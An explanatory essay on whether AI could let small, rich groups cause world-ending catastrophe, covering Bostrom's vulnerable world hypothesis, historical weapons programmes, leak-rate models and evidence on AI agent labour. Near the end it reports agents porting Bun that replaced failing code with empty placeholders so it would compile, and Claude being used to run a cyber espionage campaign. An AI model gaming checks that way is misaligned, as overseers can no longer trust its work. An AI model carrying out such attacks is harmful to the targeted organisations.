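# Whether advanced AI lets small, well-resourced groups destroy the world, and what enforcement would prevent it

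## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Since the middle of the twentieth century, a few states have had weapons that could kill a large part of humanity, but no private group appears to have had any. Some private individuals and organisations have enough money for such weapons, but they would also need many people willing to design, build, guard and use them. If an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do that work, a small group with large resources would not have to recruit, persuade or trust those people, and might manage what only states could do before. In the extreme case, it might destroy the world, which means causing human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

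### The argument in steps

The argument has seven steps, and each could fail on its own.

1. A project to destroy the world needs skill, materials, money and willing people. This holds only if no cheap recipe exists. If someone found a way to end civilisation with household goods, neither money nor people would matter much, and AI would add little. The step also presupposes that a well-supplied project could succeed at all.
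2. Willing people have been a limit of their own. For this to be true, some groups must have had the money and the intent and still have failed, or never begun, because they could not find, trust or keep enough people. If a shortage of materials was what stopped them, a substitute for people changes little.
3. AI can do the work of those people. The AI has to be good enough, including at the laboratory and factory work that takes hands. It also has to obey, either because its developer built no effective refusals into it or because the group found a way round them.
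4. Groups with few people and much money therefore gain destructive power that only states used to have. Everything else the project needs must be for sale, to a buyer whom neither sellers nor police stop. And defenders, who have AI too, must fail to keep up.
5. Prevention must therefore become stronger. This follows if some of these groups would really try, and if present policing would let too many attempts through.
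6. Building that prevention can cause conflict. Some state would have to regard the inspections, the bans or a rival's control over AI as a threat worth fighting about, and the parties would have to miss whatever bargain could have spared them the fight.
7. Conflict can harm work on alignment, the effort to make an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. Alignment work would have to depend on things that conflict destroys, such as time and cooperation, and the loss would have to outweigh any benefit from conflict slowing dangerous AI down.

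An argument with many steps seems stronger than it is when the steps are considered one at a time. For illustration, someone who gives each step an 80% probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the first four together about 41% and all seven about 21%. But the first four steps would be very bad news even if governments reacted to them calmly, so doubting step 6 is no reason to be relaxed about step 4.

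Prevention can also go wrong without any conflict. *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with large-scale suffering, lists scenarios in which AI leads to catastrophe. In one, the spread of weapons that let a weak party do enormous harm to a strong one leaves a "permanently vulnerable world". In another, surveillance that is necessary against rogue actors spreads to other purposes and ends in totalitarian rule. Wars that AI causes or worsens appear under a separate heading. Step 6 therefore names one of several dangers of prevention, and someone could reject that step and still think prevention dangerous.

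As for step 2, people matter to a project both because they do the work and because they can refuse to do it. *AI-enabled power grabs*, a page by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how refusal can constrain a military commander. Human soldiers can mutiny against unlawful orders, and a commander who made a military AI loyal to himself would no longer face that check. The page is about seizing power, and someone who wants to rule a country generally wants it intact, but the risk of refusal also constrains a plan to destroy the world, perhaps more strongly. A coup offers its recruits a share of the spoils, whereas a plan to kill everyone offers them nothing an ordinary person would want, so more of them would probably walk away or go to the police.

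### Which groups, and which AI

A small, well-resourced group is one with few willing participants but a lot of money, computing power or equipment relative to its size. It could be a rich individual, a sect, a criminal organisation, the leadership of a firm or a faction within a state.

A lone individual with few resources poses a different problem. Such a person can use only what is cheap and easy to get, and so could endanger the world only if the means of destroying it became cheap. Prevention would then require watching nearly all of the world's billions of people. A group that spends heavily is conspicuous because it buys equipment, rents buildings and moves money, and there are far fewer such groups to watch.

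A large state already has enough people, so it doesn't need AI to make up for a shortage of accomplices, though AI may make it more dangerous in other ways. It also has territory, a population and a government that wants to survive, so other states can threaten it and bargain with it. They have no such leverage over a sect that welcomes the end of the world. The distinction is less clear when a faction takes control of a state's equipment without the consent of most of the people who run it. This report treats such a faction as a small group, because it too lacks willing participants and would gain from using AI in their place.

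Misuse, in which people choose the catastrophe and an obedient AI carries out their instructions, also differs from loss of control, in which an AI pursues a goal that nobody gave it, against the wishes of everyone including its makers. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a blog post about loss of control, describes how AI systems no cleverer than people could overpower humanity by quickly coming to rival it in numbers and resources. Numbers matter for misuse too, because if copies of a skilled worker are that plentiful, a group that controls even a small share of them has a workforce larger than any conspiracy in history.

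Alignment is aimed mainly at preventing AI from escaping human control, and success there would not by itself remove the danger of misuse. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and human survival, calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. That entity could be the leader of a doomsday sect, in which case the AI would work for the sect.

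Developers can choose another entity. A company can train its model to refuse anyone who wants help with a weapon, and a model aligned with humanity as a whole would presumably refuse too. But every developer of a sufficiently capable model would have to make that choice and keep others from undoing it. This includes developers who release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify them. Progress on alignment, in the narrow sense of obedience, also makes step 3 of the argument more likely to be true, because conspirators want a workforce that follows instructions and keeps quiet, and an AI that does neither reliably is of little use to them.

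*ASI existential risk*, the text of a talk about artificial superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people), takes this much further. Its author argues that the fundamental danger is the power such AI confers and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He observes that many people find an AI revolt implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no danger to human survival. He also holds that much alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities and leaves the world as vulnerable to them as before. Alignment is insufficient almost by definition, but the claim that it makes things worse is empirical and much harder to establish. It depends on how much sooner the capabilities arrive because of alignment work, and on how likely AI would have been to escape human control without that work.

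The underlying idea is at least ten years old. In *Handling destructive technology*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) wrote that solving AI control, roughly what people now call alignment, is just "delaying the inevitable" with respect to the need for global coordination, but that it seems high-impact anyway. These claims are compatible because some later technology will require coordination whether or not AI stays under control, but a civilisation that loses control of its AI first will not survive to coordinate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit best known for warning about loss of control of AI, also treats the two dangers separately. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its ideas on AI governance, a lasting global moratorium on dangerous AI would give people time to solve the safety problems and to adapt to threats from new weapons technologies.

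### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known statement of the general worry about destructive technology is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than caution. No one can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

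The urn metaphor makes invention look more random than it is, since scientists and their funders have some control over what they pursue. But when many groups work independently, one group's restraint does not stop the others from inventing the same thing.

Bostrom's main illustration is an altered history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make, and partly for that reason only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote. In his altered history, a bomb needs only a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object in the right arrangement.

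Szilard sees the danger and wants his colleagues to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the secret. Even if he persuades President Roosevelt and the government closes the physics departments, the dismissed physicists will speculate about the reason until some of them guess right, and scientists abroad will discover the method on their own. The authorities could try to confiscate the ingredients, but no civilisation can do without metal. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious destroy many cities, the survivors give up glass and electricity, and the authorities keep control with informants, house raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, societies break into factions and fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

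The hypothesis generalises from this. If technological development continues, Bostrom proposes, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
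- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It lacks a dependable way to solve coordination problems between states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and thinks only that nobody has grounds to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis would be hard to refute because it does not specify a technology or a date, so even a century without a black ball would not rule out drawing one next.

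Bostrom's hypothesis counts an event as "devastation" if it kills at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade. He also mentions a stricter version, about extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He prefers the lower threshold because he wants to know when drastic measures are justified, and people who dislike surveillance or world government might accept them to prevent much less than extinction. That seems right for policy, but an argument that a group could cause devastation in this sense doesn't show that it could destroy the world. Seven billion survivors might rebuild, and a weapon that kills a billion people may be unable to reach the rest.

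The hypothesis also does not entail doom. A vulnerability can close again if someone invents an affordable defence. Failing that, the world can still be stable with respect to it if civilisation leaves the default condition in the right way. Bostrom considers four routes: restricting technology, changing the spread of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He sees only limited promise in the first two. Steps 5 and 6 of the argument concern the other two. He thinks policing would require real-time surveillance of the whole world to provide general protection.

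### Types of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. Type 0 is an accident that nobody could reasonably have avoided, because the technology's risk is hidden and even well-coordinated actors would use it. He cites the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 as evidence that experts can miss such risks. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute to the yield. If the earlier calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere had contained a similar mistake, everyone would have died.

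In a type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which each side could track the other's missile submarines but neither could see a launch coming. The side that struck first would survive, or believe it would, and fear of being struck first might be enough to start the war. In type 2b, no single actor is decisive, but many people each do something slightly harmful because it benefits them, and the combined harm is devastating, as it would be if greenhouse gases warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. Both types depend on ordinary motives. Type 2a matters again in step 6, where states that fear one another's AI are in much the same position as those two nuclear powers.

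Type 1 is the "easy nukes" case, and the one that bears on small groups. Here a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Ease and destructiveness can stand in for each other. Very roughly, a type-1 vulnerability exists when

N × q × d ≥ D,

where N is the number of actors able to carry out an attack, q the share of them who would, d the damage from one attack and D the threshold of devastation. If almost anyone can make a hydrogen bomb, N is in the billions and a minute q is enough. At four million deaths a city, 300 attacks reach the threshold of 1.2 billion. Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy a city in that world, out of hatred, delusion, revenge or greed, or just to see what would happen.

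Bostrom then considers a harder task, in which five semi-skilled people need a whole year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks most cities would probably survive this, though an organisation with the resources of Al-Qaeda in 2001, or of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, would become much more dangerous. If the same team could instead spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single point of release, he expects that civilisation would fall within a few years, because one success would be enough. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he judges that they would likely have used them.

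Small, well-resourced groups belong at this end of the scale. There are few of them, so N is low, and they threaten civilisation only if d is very large. That requires either a weapon that spreads by itself or a single group that carries out hundreds of attacks. Bostrom remarks that even where one bomb is fairly easy to make, building hundreds and getting them unnoticed into hundreds of cities would be a formidable undertaking for one person. Much of the difficulty is a lack of labour. In his scenarios, destruction becomes easier because someone discovers an easier method. AI could have a similar effect without making the method easier, by supplying the labour, provided that labour was what such groups lacked.

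## Why weapons of mass destruction have needed many people

Needing many people can restrain a destructive project in three ways. Its leaders have to find people with scarce skills and persuade them to join. Anyone who joins and understands the purpose may reveal it, out of conscience, for a reward or through carelessness. And anyone whose work is hard to replace may refuse to do it, which can stop the project even if nobody outside hears of it.

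Each of these restraints depends on a different group of people. The project has to recruit all its workers, including builders and cleaners. The risk of a leak depends mainly on how many people know the project's purpose, and the risk of refusal depends on how many of those people are indispensable. A leader who hides the purpose from most of the staff can therefore employ a huge workforce while only a few people knowingly take part. Staff totals are the easiest figures to find, but they overstate how many willing people a project needed.

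### Labour and skill

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the standard example of a weapon that took a national effort. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein counts its staff from a declassified personnel report. The bomb was little more than a theory in late 1942, and twenty-two months later the project reached its peak of 125,310 employees. Because people kept leaving and being replaced, Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on it during the war, roughly one American in 250. The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of US spending on the war. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists four bombs as the result: one for a test, the two that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and one left over. The Soviet bomb took about 600,000 people, according to estimates Wellerstein has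 seen.

Few of the Manhattan Project's workers did design work. Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists worked on the bomb, and its associated sites had a couple of thousand staff at most. Most of the other workers built and ran the factories that made the nuclear material. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the largest factory site by staff, had cost nearly $1.2 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings. Nuclear weapons therefore needed many people partly because they needed so much industrial labour.

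About a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford, the Manhattan Project site in Washington state, left every month. Three resigned for every one dismissed, citing reasons such as illness, another job or the living conditions. The government could tolerate this turnover because it could hire openly by the thousand and because most of those who left knew nothing sensitive. A criminal group that lost staff at that rate would not stay secret for long.

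A group can avoid some of this labour if somebody else has already done it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium-enrichment machines from the Netherlands in the 1970s and then led the laboratory that made material for Pakistan's bomb. From the late 1980s until 2003, he and perhaps a few dozen associates sold designs and machinery to Iran, North Korea and Libya, which alone paid about $100 million. They worked through firms in several countries, and some of these firms did not know what their products were for.

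So few people could sell so much because thousands had already worked for years at Khan's state laboratory. The customers were governments, which were supposed to supply the remaining labour themselves. Libya had money but too few trained engineers to do this, and it never got a working plant. After it gave up the programme, inspectors found much of the equipment still in crates.

Libya was short of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing a job, usually alongside someone who already has it, and cannot fully write down. So was Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that attacked the Tokyo subway and the closest historical case to a small group with large resources. The main source on its weapons is *Aum Shinrikyo* (second edition, 2012), a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The researchers interviewed former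 leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, summarises it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

Bleek writes that Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. But only an inner circle of roughly a dozen carried out its killings and chemical and biological attacks. Other members helped staff the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what they were making. So although Aum was large, few of its members were in a position to leak its plans or refuse to take part in them.

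The sect controlled about two dozen properties in Japan, had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, and spent millions of dollars on chemical and biological weapons. It bought a military helicopter, assault rifles and rifle-making machinery from the former Soviet Union. It also bought land in Australia, where it hoped to find uranium for a nuclear bomb.

The sect had money but lacked the necessary expertise. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work on viruses, but he had to grow bacteria and lacked practical experience with them. In 1990 and 1993 the sect made large volumes of liquid and released it in and around Tokyo, at targets that included the parliament, the Imperial Palace and two American naval bases. It seems to have harmed nobody. One member reportedly slipped into a production tank, nearly drowned and showed no sign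 of illness afterwards. The sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to make groups like his waste time on them.

Bleek lists so many separate failures that fixing any one of them would probably not have been enough. At the launch of the CNAS study, Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" and that chemical weapons depend less on it (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Aum did manage to make the nerve agent sarin. Its attack on the subway in March 1995 eventually killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500 (Zanders, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, 2016). The attack came after five years of trying to kill on a much larger scale.

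Aum was also badly run. Bleek describes short attention spans, impatience with technical problems and a programme that restarted on Asahara's whim. He thinks this mismanagement explains the failure about as well as the difficulty of the task does. That counts against the claim that people were the limiting factor, since a better-organised sect with the same members might have got further. Aum also already had thousands of members, and one or two experienced specialists would probably have helped it more than another thousand believers.

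Still, Aum lacked specialists because it had to recruit in secret. A state can choose from everyone in the country with the right training. Aum could not advertise the post, so it had to take whoever already believed in Asahara, and loyal followers are seldom the best available scientists. The need for secrecy also apparently kept it from ordering organisms from legitimate collections, because it feared that the police would trace the purchase after an attack. Bleek warns against generalising much from one very odd sect, and he expects that future groups may be less inept.

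### Leaks

People who doubt conspiracy theories often say that someone would have talked. David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this into a mathematical model, in order to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would need far too many silent people. He assumes that one leak from inside is enough to expose a conspiracy, and that leaks occur independently of one another. If N people know the secret, and each has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, the chance of exposure within t years is

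L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]).

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one person leaks within a year, and Grimes uses it as the yearly rate of exposure.

To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that came out: PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated after a cure existed; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. He assumed that each secret had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. For PRISM, with up to 30,000 people over six years, this gives a leak rate of 4.09 in a million per person per year. The rate is 4.20 in a million for Tuskegee and 245 in a million for the FBI scandal, which involved only 500 people over six years.

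At the lowest rate, a secret that 10,000 people share has a 4.0% chance of leaking each year. Over ten years, the chance of a leak, L, is 1 − exp(−0.40), or about 33%. If 20 people share the secret, the chance is about 0.008% each year and about 0.08% over ten years. At the FBI rate, the 20 people have about a 5% chance of leaking it over ten years, and the 10,000 are almost certain to. Grimes also calculated that, at the lowest rate, up to 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure.

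Grimes's original equation was wrong for conspiracies in which the number of people changes, for instance because members die. It implied that the chance a secret had already come out could fall over time, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaces the product of time and rate with an integral of the rate over time. The two versions agree when the number of people is constant, so the figures above are still correct.

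Grimes's inputs are a bigger problem than his calculus. Martin Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that the 30,000 people Grimes counted for PRISM were the entire staff of the NSA, including janitors, and that the number who worked on PRISM may have been in the hundreds or even the tens. Grimes deliberately chose high numbers because they make conspirators look better at keeping secrets, which makes his case against conspiracy theories harder to prove. But they also make small groups look very safe from exposure. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, the same calculation gives a leak rate a hundred times higher, and 20 people would then have about an 8% chance of exposure in ten years instead of 0.08%. Robbins also objects that Grimes's sample included no conspiracy of 10 or 20 people.

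In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen finds errors in the opposite direction. Grimes used only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that did not. A leak may also fail to expose a secret. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees also tried to raise the alarm, but little happened until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. Peter Buxtun had tried several times before he exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972. Hagen also cites the philosopher M. R. X. Dentith's criticism that none of Grimes's three whistleblowers had been a conspirator.

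Because the estimate has errors in both directions, 0.08% is not a reliable figure for the chance that a real group of 20 gets caught. The comparison between group sizes is more reliable, because for fairly small numbers the risk is roughly proportional to the number of people who know. Other things being equal, 20 people run about a 500th of the yearly risk that 10,000 do. If AI replaced most of a project's staff, there would be far fewer people who could inform on it.

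But large staffs have kept secrets for many years. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian Soviet organisation, began developing biological weapons in 1974, two years after the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, and made them in large quantities. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later put its staff at more than 30,000. The Soviet government hid its budget, so its cost is uncertain. Western governments got their first detailed insider account only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

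At Grimes's lowest rate, a secret shared by 30,000 people has an 82% chance of being exposed within fifteen years, so Biopreparat was lucky to stay secret, but not astonishingly lucky. At the FBI rate, exposure within five years would have been almost certain. Many of the staff probably did not know the program's real purpose, and those who did lived in a police state. In 1979 a related military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, killing more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them for years.

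The Manhattan Project kept its secret from the public mainly by telling its own staff very little. Most workers did not know what they were making, according to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*, and Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* reports that almost no one in Congress knew about the project. A leak restrains a project only if it reaches someone willing and able to intervene. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed much of the design to the Soviet Union, but Soviet intelligence had no wish to publish what it learned, so the leak did nothing to stop the bomb.

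The Khan network was a tiny fraction of that size, and an insider helped bring it down. American and British intelligence services penetrated it, and Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who worked for the network, has said he informed for the CIA. The network had been selling for about fifteen years when the authorities stopped a ship carrying parts to Libya in October 2003. Khan confessed on television four months later.

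Aum had at least one would-be informer early on. In 1988 a follower died by accident during a ritual, and the leaders secretly burned the body. Shuji Taguchi, a disciple who had helped with the cover-up, later said he would go to the police, and Asahara had him killed, according to Fair Observer. In 1994 Aum was still killing dissidents and kidnapping members who tried to flee, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

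*Suspicious conspiracy theories* repeats the philosopher Charles Pigden's definition of a "defectible" conspiracy as one whose members lose little and gain much by betraying it. Aum made betrayal as dangerous as it could. Members of its inner circle also couldn't go to the police without confessing to their own crimes. But people who stay silent out of fear may still want to talk, so Grimes's rates may be far too low for such a group. Suppose that each year 1% of members who know about a murderous plot manage to inform on it. A plot known to twenty people would then have about an 84% chance of exposure within ten years. One informer in a sect is weak evidence about the true rate, but it is a reason to doubt that small groups are safe from their own members.

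Grimes leaves out discovery by outsiders, who were slow to discover what Aum was doing. Nobody noticed the sect's failed biological attacks of 1990, because they had no victims. When neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul smell from one of its buildings, the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The sect released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, and nine months later it was still free to release sarin on the Tokyo subway.

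The police disrupted the programme once, by accident. In autumn 1990 they arrested three of the sect's leaders for buying land fraudulently, not knowing that Aum was building chemical weapons facilities on it. The arrests led the sect to expect a raid, so it dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not return seriously to biological weapons until 1992.

If a sect of 10,000 could carry out several biological attacks without anyone noticing, smaller groups may also have tried and failed. The historical record mostly covers groups that hurt somebody, so it is a poor guide to how often dissent or the need for secrecy has stopped others.

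### Refusal

People's refusal to take part has not stopped any of these four projects. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after he learned that Germany was not building a bomb. Historians know of no other scientist who resigned from the Manhattan Project for moral reasons. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned the president not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering it surrender terms. Neither the resignation nor the petition deprived the project of anything it could not replace, and the United States dropped the bombs the following month.

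But skilled people's willingness to build terrible weapons for a state is weak evidence that they would do it for a private group with no enemy to point to. The Manhattan Project was easy to recruit for. It was legal, it paid wages, and those who knew its purpose mostly thought they were saving their country from Hitler. Most of those who might have objected didn't know there was anything to object to. Biopreparat's scientists could tell themselves that the Americans were surely doing the same, and they had a great deal to lose by speaking up.

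Aum's inner circle did not refuse either, even though it was working for a private group. Bleek attributes this partly to gradual escalation. Its members began by hiding an accidental death, went on to murder individuals, and only then attacked crowds. Each crime made the next one easier to commit and made it more dangerous to leave the group. A leader who needs only a dozen people can choose them slowly and test them on smaller crimes. Doing that with the thousands of engineers and technicians who worked on a state programme would be much harder, and everyone who failed a test would be a potential witness.

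It is impossible to know how often refusal has prevented such a project from starting, because a rich man who drops the idea after two biologists react with horror leaves no record. This makes refusal the hardest of the three restraints to measure. The four projects that went ahead do not show that refusal fails, since all four had passed the stage at which it would have been most effective.

The staff of these programmes were also never asked to help kill everyone, including themselves. Asahara taught that the apocalypse was inevitable and that only members of the sect would survive it, and later that they should bring it about. His followers expected to survive the catastrophe they were working towards.

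## How AI lets money replace people

Money solves only some of a secret project's staffing problems. Good pay will staff a legal factory, but it is much less likely to persuade a stranger to help with mass murder and keep quiet about it. If a group can buy the same work from an AI, it doesn't have to recruit someone who might refuse or talk.

### From money to a workforce

The group first spends its money on compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI systems. It can buy chips, rent them, or pay a company that runs a model on its own chips. It then uses the compute to run copies of a model. Training an advanced model is very expensive, but copying one costs almost nothing. So once one copy can do a skilled worker's job, the group can run as many copies as it can afford, and none of them needs further training.

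Copies of an AI model don't pose the same risk of leaks and refusals as human staff. A copy will report its users or refuse to help them only if its developer designed it to, or if its training happened to produce that behaviour. But a company that runs the model for customers can read their requests, so a group that rents its AI workforce has a supplier that could report it.

AI would have to do nearly all the work of a large project before a small group could carry it out. This is a version of Amdahl's law, which says that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the remaining parts. At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder. If a project would need n people and AI does a share a of the work, then (1 − a) × n people remain. For a project of 1,000 people, 100 are left when AI does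 90% of the work, and 20 are left when it does 98%. Cutting the workforce by 90% would transform most industries, but a plot with 100 members would still be hard to recruit for and keep secret.

Anthropic considers much larger savings in labour possible. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in one of the company's scenarios, people still set the direction of research, but companies of 100 people do the work of organisations of 100,000. At that ratio, one person could carry out a project that would otherwise take 1,000.

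The workers AI can't yet replace don't all have to be conspirators. So far, AI is best at work done on a computer, including design, planning and coordination. People in those roles are usually the ones who have to know what a project is for. Builders and technicians can often do their jobs without knowing, as most of the Manhattan Project's workers did. A group might therefore need very few willing participants well before AI can do everything, provided it can hire the remaining workers under a false pretext and they don't become suspicious.

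### Software and hacking

This substitution has gone furthest in software. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, used AI agents to rewrite it in a different programming language. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by itself, such as by editing files and running programs. Sumner writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the original had 535,496 lines of code and that about 64 copies of Claude ported it in 11 days while he supervised. The work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same job.

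Sumner organised the agents much like a company. One wrote a piece of code, two others saw only the finished change and were told to find faults in it, and another applied the corrections. At first the agents kept disrupting one another's work because they shared storage, and when Sumner asked them to get the program to compile, they replaced the parts that failed with empty placeholders. He edited their instructions, and the placeholders stopped appearing within a few hours, which is faster than most managers could correct a bad habit in 64 employees.

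Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a model that was not yet public. The task also suited agents unusually well, because the old program specified almost exactly what the new one should do, and existing tests, with more than a million checks, showed whether it did. The port still introduced 19 known faults, which Sumner and his colleagues later fixed.

One engineer did the work of three, which is a modest saving in headcount, but the gain in speed was much larger. Sumner would have needed about 100 people to do three people's work for a year in 11 days, if anyone could divide the work that finely. The price was also low, at about $10 an hour for each copy if 64 ran the whole time. At that rate, $10 million buys a million hours of work, as much as 500 full-time employees do in a year. This is only a rough guide, because an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more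 or much less than an hour of a person's. Aum Shinrikyo also spent millions on its weapons, but that money did not get it an experienced bacteriologist.

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If they ran day and night, they worked as many hours as 126,000 people with 40-hour weeks, about the peak staff of the Manhattan Project. People at Anthropic still direct them. The company estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rates none of the work it measured as fully autonomous.

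OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, counts 3.1 workdays of agent labour for each human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If agents are cheap, a company will give them much work it would never have paid a person to do.

Agents can also work on longer tasks than before. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes about half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, as "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. A weapons project takes years, so somebody would have to break it into shorter tasks and notice when the results do not fit together. Agents may eventually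 do that as well, but a project can tolerate agents failing half their tasks only if someone can identify the failures.

Breaking into computer networks used to need teams of scarce specialists. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May it reported that a newer version succeeded more often. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result applies mainly to poorly defended networks, though there are many of those.

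In at least one real case, a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few, according to Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, but outsiders could not examine the evidence behind this estimate. Some of the passwords that Claude reported obtaining did not work, so the operators had to check its results. A state-sponsored group is not short of staff, but a group without that staff could have organised its work in the same way.

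### Research and judgement

A group developing a new weapon would have no large, ready-made set of tests to check its work against. It would have to decide which ideas to pursue, recognise dead ends and tell real successes from apparent ones. AI agents are much worse at this than at programming, although how well they do depends heavily on how easily they can measure success.

Anthropic gave nine AI agents an alignment research problem about how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The Next Web reported that the agents closed 97% of a performance gap with about $18,000 of compute, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. A program could score each attempt, so the agents could try many ideas and keep whatever raised the score.

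Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed that advantage by choosing two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. For each, they gave an agent the research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use and further credits for running experiments. The agent could search the web but not find the answer there. The researchers who wrote the original papers, after months of work on the same questions, graded the agent's papers as they would for a conference.

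The agents did all the engineering without help, but made little progress on the research questions. Their two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed directions much like the researchers' own, but dismissed them based on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats, and finished early with more than half their AI budget unspent.

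These results are good evidence that the judgement of mid-2026 agents was well behind their technical skill. However, they come from only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a model from a different company and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem was probably not specific to one system. The researchers plan to test some of the newer models that are already available.

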